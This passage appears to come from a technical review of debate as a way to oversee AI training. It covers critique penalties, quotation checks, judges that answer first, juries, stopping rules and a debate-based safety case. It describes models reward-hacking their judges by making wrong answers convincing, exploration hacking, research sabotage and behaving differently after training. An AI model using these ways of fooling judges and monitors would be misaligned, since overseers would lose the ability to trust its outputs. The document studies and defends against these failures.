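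A penalty for spurious critiques is harder to design. Suppose that when the critic attacks, the judge rejects 90% of wrong solutions and 40% of right ones, and that when the critic concedes, the judge rejects 10% of either kind. The critic's reward is the share rejected, minus a penalty for attacking a right solution. With these made-up figures, the critic does best to attack in the following cases:

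| Average penalty for attacking a right solution | When attacking earns more than conceding |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always |
| 0.3 | Whenever there is any chance of an error |
| 0.5 | When the chance of an error is above 20% |
| 1.0 | When it is above 47% |
| 2.0 | When it is above 68% |

A penalty of 0.5 for each spurious attack seems reasonable here, but a penalty of 2 would stop a critic from reporting a mistake it is 60% sure it has found. If only one question in ten has a label, the penalty on labelled questions must be 5 to average 0.5 across all questions. If the critic can tell which questions have labels, it will avoid spurious attacks only on those.

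The label also covers only the final answer, so a critic would be penalized for correctly pointing out that a solution reached the correct answer, 704, through two mistakes that cancelled out. The team could instead let the judge decide which critiques are spurious, but then the proposer would gain by persuading the judge to reject sound objections.

Checking quotations is much simpler. Before the judge reads a critique, a program can search the solution for each quotation and delete from the critique any it doesn't find. This would remove invented quotations like those DeepMind's critic used against the weakened judge. Judges in the hidden-story experiments did worse without verified quotations, so there is good reason to expect the rule to help. It would not stop a critic from falsely saying that the proposer misread the question. For code, a program could also run the solution on any input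 that the critic says makes it fail, although it would often need to know the correct output.

### A judge that answers first

These rules limit what the debaters can do, but the judge's task can change too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that decide whether an answer is right without seeing the correct one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each school maths question and then judged them itself. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. The model had to answer without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low and left many mistakes for the judge to catch.

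After two rounds of training, Zhou compared the verdicts with the reference answers to 1,319 test questions. The model and the judge never saw these reference answers, and they played no part in training. Zhou also showed the same answers to judges from other model families:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge approved | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
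| Wrong answers approved by the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers approved by Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Wrong answers approved by Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong answers approved by the larger Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

(The "after" figures in the first two rows are averages of three runs. The rows on wrong answers come from one run.)

The model's mistakes became more convincing to others as well as to the judge it trained with. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out and shorter on average than those it accepted before, but their arithmetic was wrong, so a bias toward long answers does not fully explain the judge's errors. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval did not become inflated, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

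Telling the judge to recalculate the answer and reject it if unsure helped little. On a smaller set of 128 questions, the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it approved only 1.2%. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases. The 1.2% figure is imprecise because it represents about one wrong answer, but the difference is large. On the full test set, a judge that solved each question without seeing the model's answer approved about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

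Zhou explains this by noting that a judge that answers independently can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should approve at most about 7% of wrong answers. The judge that was only told to recalculate approved ten times as many, so it can't have been working independently.

The method also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, a judge that solved each question without seeing the model's answer approved none of roughly 380 wrong answers. With a Gemma model, ordinary judging led to hacking in three of five runs, while independent judging prevented it in all three. The new reward stopped the Qwen model's hacking but didn't teach it much maths, since its accuracy stayed about the same.

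These results are impressive, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the model, which was not allowed to reason, got about 20% right. A judge that can solve most of the problems itself gives verdicts that are close to a truth-grounded reward with occasional errors. Debate, however, is meant for cases where the model is more capable than the judge.

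A weaker judge would have more trouble. In Zhou's programming tests, where the judge picked its favourite of 16 programs, answering first reduced the gap between the judge's approval and actual correctness from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion. DeepMind's judge solved only 66.7% of its test problems alone. If it approved only answers that matched its own, it would reject every correct solution to the problems it couldn't solve, which are the ones a stronger model has the most to learn from. On the secretary's letters problem, a judge that also assumed letter 9 always arrives next would get 128 itself and approve the wrong answer.

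Debate could relax this restriction. The judge might write its own answer, read both sides, and then explain why it kept or changed that answer. A critic that saw the judge's answer could point out the mistake in it. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Zhou's experiments had no critic. It would also require one extra solution for every verdict.

Essays and research plans have no single answer for a judge to write down, so Zhou suggests that the judge commit to marking criteria before reading the work. Liu and colleagues, who studied debates about detective stories, similarly suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a side. Neither idea has been tested as a training safeguard in debate, and giving judges marking criteria did not prevent hacking in the earlier essay-writing experiments.

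### Diverse juries

Another proposal is to use several different judges. If a single judge makes the same kind of error repeatedly, a dishonest debater can win by exploiting it, but a trick that fools one judge may fail on the others. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Voudouris and colleagues make the theoretical case for this.

Zhou's results are discouraging for the simplest version. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges approved an answer only if all three did. After training, it still approved 55% of the wrong answers in the best of three runs, and 65% on average. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers the panel approved rose from 41% to 73%, and the share approved by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

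The panel failed mainly because each judge was bad at spotting these mistakes, and only partly because the judges shared blind spots. In the run where all three judges approved 55% of the wrong answers, they individually approved 91%, 57% and 92%. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have approved about 48% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92).

Zhou also proves a more general limit. If every judge is more likely to approve an answer the more plausible it looks, no voting rule in which an extra approval can only help the answer will reliably reject the most plausible mistakes. The proof doesn't cover a jury whose members judge in different ways. For example, a panel with one member that solves the problem first would have rejected nearly all of Zhou's wrong answers. This suggests that differences in method may matter more than differences in model family, although a jury that reads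 debates could behave differently. Carro and colleagues' mixed panels benefited from discussion, but the debaters were not training against those panels.

Majority votes can also hide useful disagreement. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges claims for which the evidence conflicted. On one dataset, individual judges wrongly chose a definite verdict in 84.0% of cases, and majority votes did so in 88.7%. On another dataset, voting made no difference. After the judges received clearer options, the panel still made 27 such mistakes on the first dataset. In 13 of them, one judge had noticed the conflict, but the other two outvoted that judge.

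A team could therefore treat a split vote as a reason to check the case by other means. But judges with the same blind spot will agree with each other, so *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often a panel's members fail together and sends risky cases to a system that checks the facts against evidence. It found that using stronger judges did not remove the risk of shared failure.

A developer could also reward only confident verdicts. The people who judged Carro and colleagues' debates were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident, so a developer would discard nearly three-quarters of its most expensive data. A panel of AI judges costs less and may not need to be large. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the quality of the verdicts fell little with as few as three members and dropped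 most sharply with two.

### When to stop

None of these measures guarantees that the judge will stay reliable, so the team has to keep testing it on the hidden questions. The team should also decide beforehand what result would make it stop training, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result if the reward is still rising.

Suppose the judge is right about 85% of solutions at the first check and 78% at a later one, with 400 fresh questions each time. The standard error of the difference is

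√(0.85 × 0.15/400 + 0.78 × 0.22/400) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. The 7-point fall is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in roughly one comparison out of 200. Over 20 checks, the risk of at least one false alarm could be as high as 10%. A sensible rule might be to pause after a fall of this size, test another 400 questions at once, and stop if they confirm it. The team would then return to the last version of the model that passed.

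The test would miss smaller changes. A fall from 85% to 82% is only 1.1 standard errors with 400 questions, and the team would need about 2,100 questions per check to detect it as clearly as the 7-point fall. Using eight solutions to each of 50 questions gives less information than using 400 different questions, because the judge will often be right or wrong about all eight. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those 400 solutions give about as much information as 89 independent ones, and the 7-point fall is only 1.2 standard errors.

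The judge's accuracy can also fall for a harmless reason. In the earlier example with a harsh critic, it fell because the proposer gave more right answers for the judge to reject. The team should therefore track the proposer's accuracy and, separately, the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. This takes more labels as the model improves, because fewer of its solutions are wrong. If 80% of its solutions are right, a check with 400 questions includes only 80 wrong solutions. The share of these that the judge accepts would have to rise from 30% to 50% before the change reached 2.6 standard errors.

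The rule should probably depend on how quickly the judge's reliability declines, not on a single minimum score. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the weakened judge was less reliable from the start. But when the proposer could reply to the critic, the weakened judge's reliability declined about as fast as the normal judge's did in ordinary debates, and the proposers ended up almost equally accurate.

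Checks also have to be frequent, at least at first. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, the scores changed so abruptly around step 400 that a team checking every 500 steps might have seen nothing until the hack was complete. A sudden rise in the reward should trigger an extra check. Tasks the model usually gets wrong are the most exposed, because the judge's approval rate can't exceed the true accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. Zhou suggests ranking tasks before training by multiplying that share by the fraction of wrong answers the judge accepts. The school maths task scores 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51 and a programming task scores 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.31, so the maths task needs closer attention.

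### The debate safety case

Finally, the team has to decide whether the trained model is safe enough for a particular use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

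The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game, so that neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster in this setting.

The third claim depends on continued training. Every answer and action goes to a debate, and the developers regularly update the model using the same reward as before. If the agent starts to behave differently because its work has changed or because it thinks training is over, the debates should correct it. A developer who stops the debates at deployment and uses only the proposer's first answer saves a lot of computing but no longer has this argument for the claim. With continued training, however, the agent may become more capable and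 find more harmful things to do.

The fourth claim involves a calculation that depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 in one run is less than one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in two runs and takes 30 bad actions in the third has the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, which is suitably cautious, but a low average error rate still allows many errors in the same run.

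They also propose debating the finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently had a 20% chance of missing a false result, all five debates would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But a paper that exploits a weakness in the judge could pass all five, for the same reason that Zhou's wrong answers passed a panel of three.

The 2026 experiments affect the four claims differently:

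| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays well | DeepMind's debaters stopped improving without clear cycles | DeepMind's critic had abilities it didn't use, and training on prover-estimator debate failed |
| Good play means correct answers | Debate kept DeepMind's judge reliable for longer | It needed word limits, and both human and AI judges have exploitable weaknesses |
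| The error rate stays low | DeepMind's proposer stayed near its peak accuracy during long training | Nobody has tested this in deployment, and late in training o3 sided more with its grader |
| The remaining errors are tolerable | None from debate experiments | None from debate experiments |

For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful arguments so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a critic might never mention one kind of flaw. One test would be to train the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed; if the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. DeepMind's runs with fixed solutions don't settle the question, because DeepMind used the correct answers to reward the critic. The failed attempt at prover-estimator debate is a more direct setback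 because the safety case was written with that protocol in mind, although the attempt used small models.

The second claim has the most evidence on both sides. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that, with a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agents became more capable, while debate held steady. But debate was barely better than combining the judge's own verdicts on several random views of each image. The opponent seemed mainly to limit judge hacking, not to expose lies in the way the theory describes. Limiting judge hacking is useful, but it gives less reason than exposing lies would to expect debate to work on questions far beyond the judge's ability.

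This claim also requires good human judgement, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts. Random errors should average out over training, but consistent ones won't, so Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. People can't read every debate, so in practice a model would usually imitate the human judges. Zhou's results show how training can find and enlarge the weaknesses of such a model.

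*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas established safety engineering considers possible harms throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because its training continues after deployment. A team could go further by writing the safety argument before training and deciding which measurement would count against each claim.

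Buhl and colleagues themselves conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Hidden labels could strengthen it somewhat by measuring the error rate directly. If the agent makes no mistakes on 400 labelled questions, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.75%. An agent with an error rate just under that limit would still average seven or eight mistakes per 1,000 actions.
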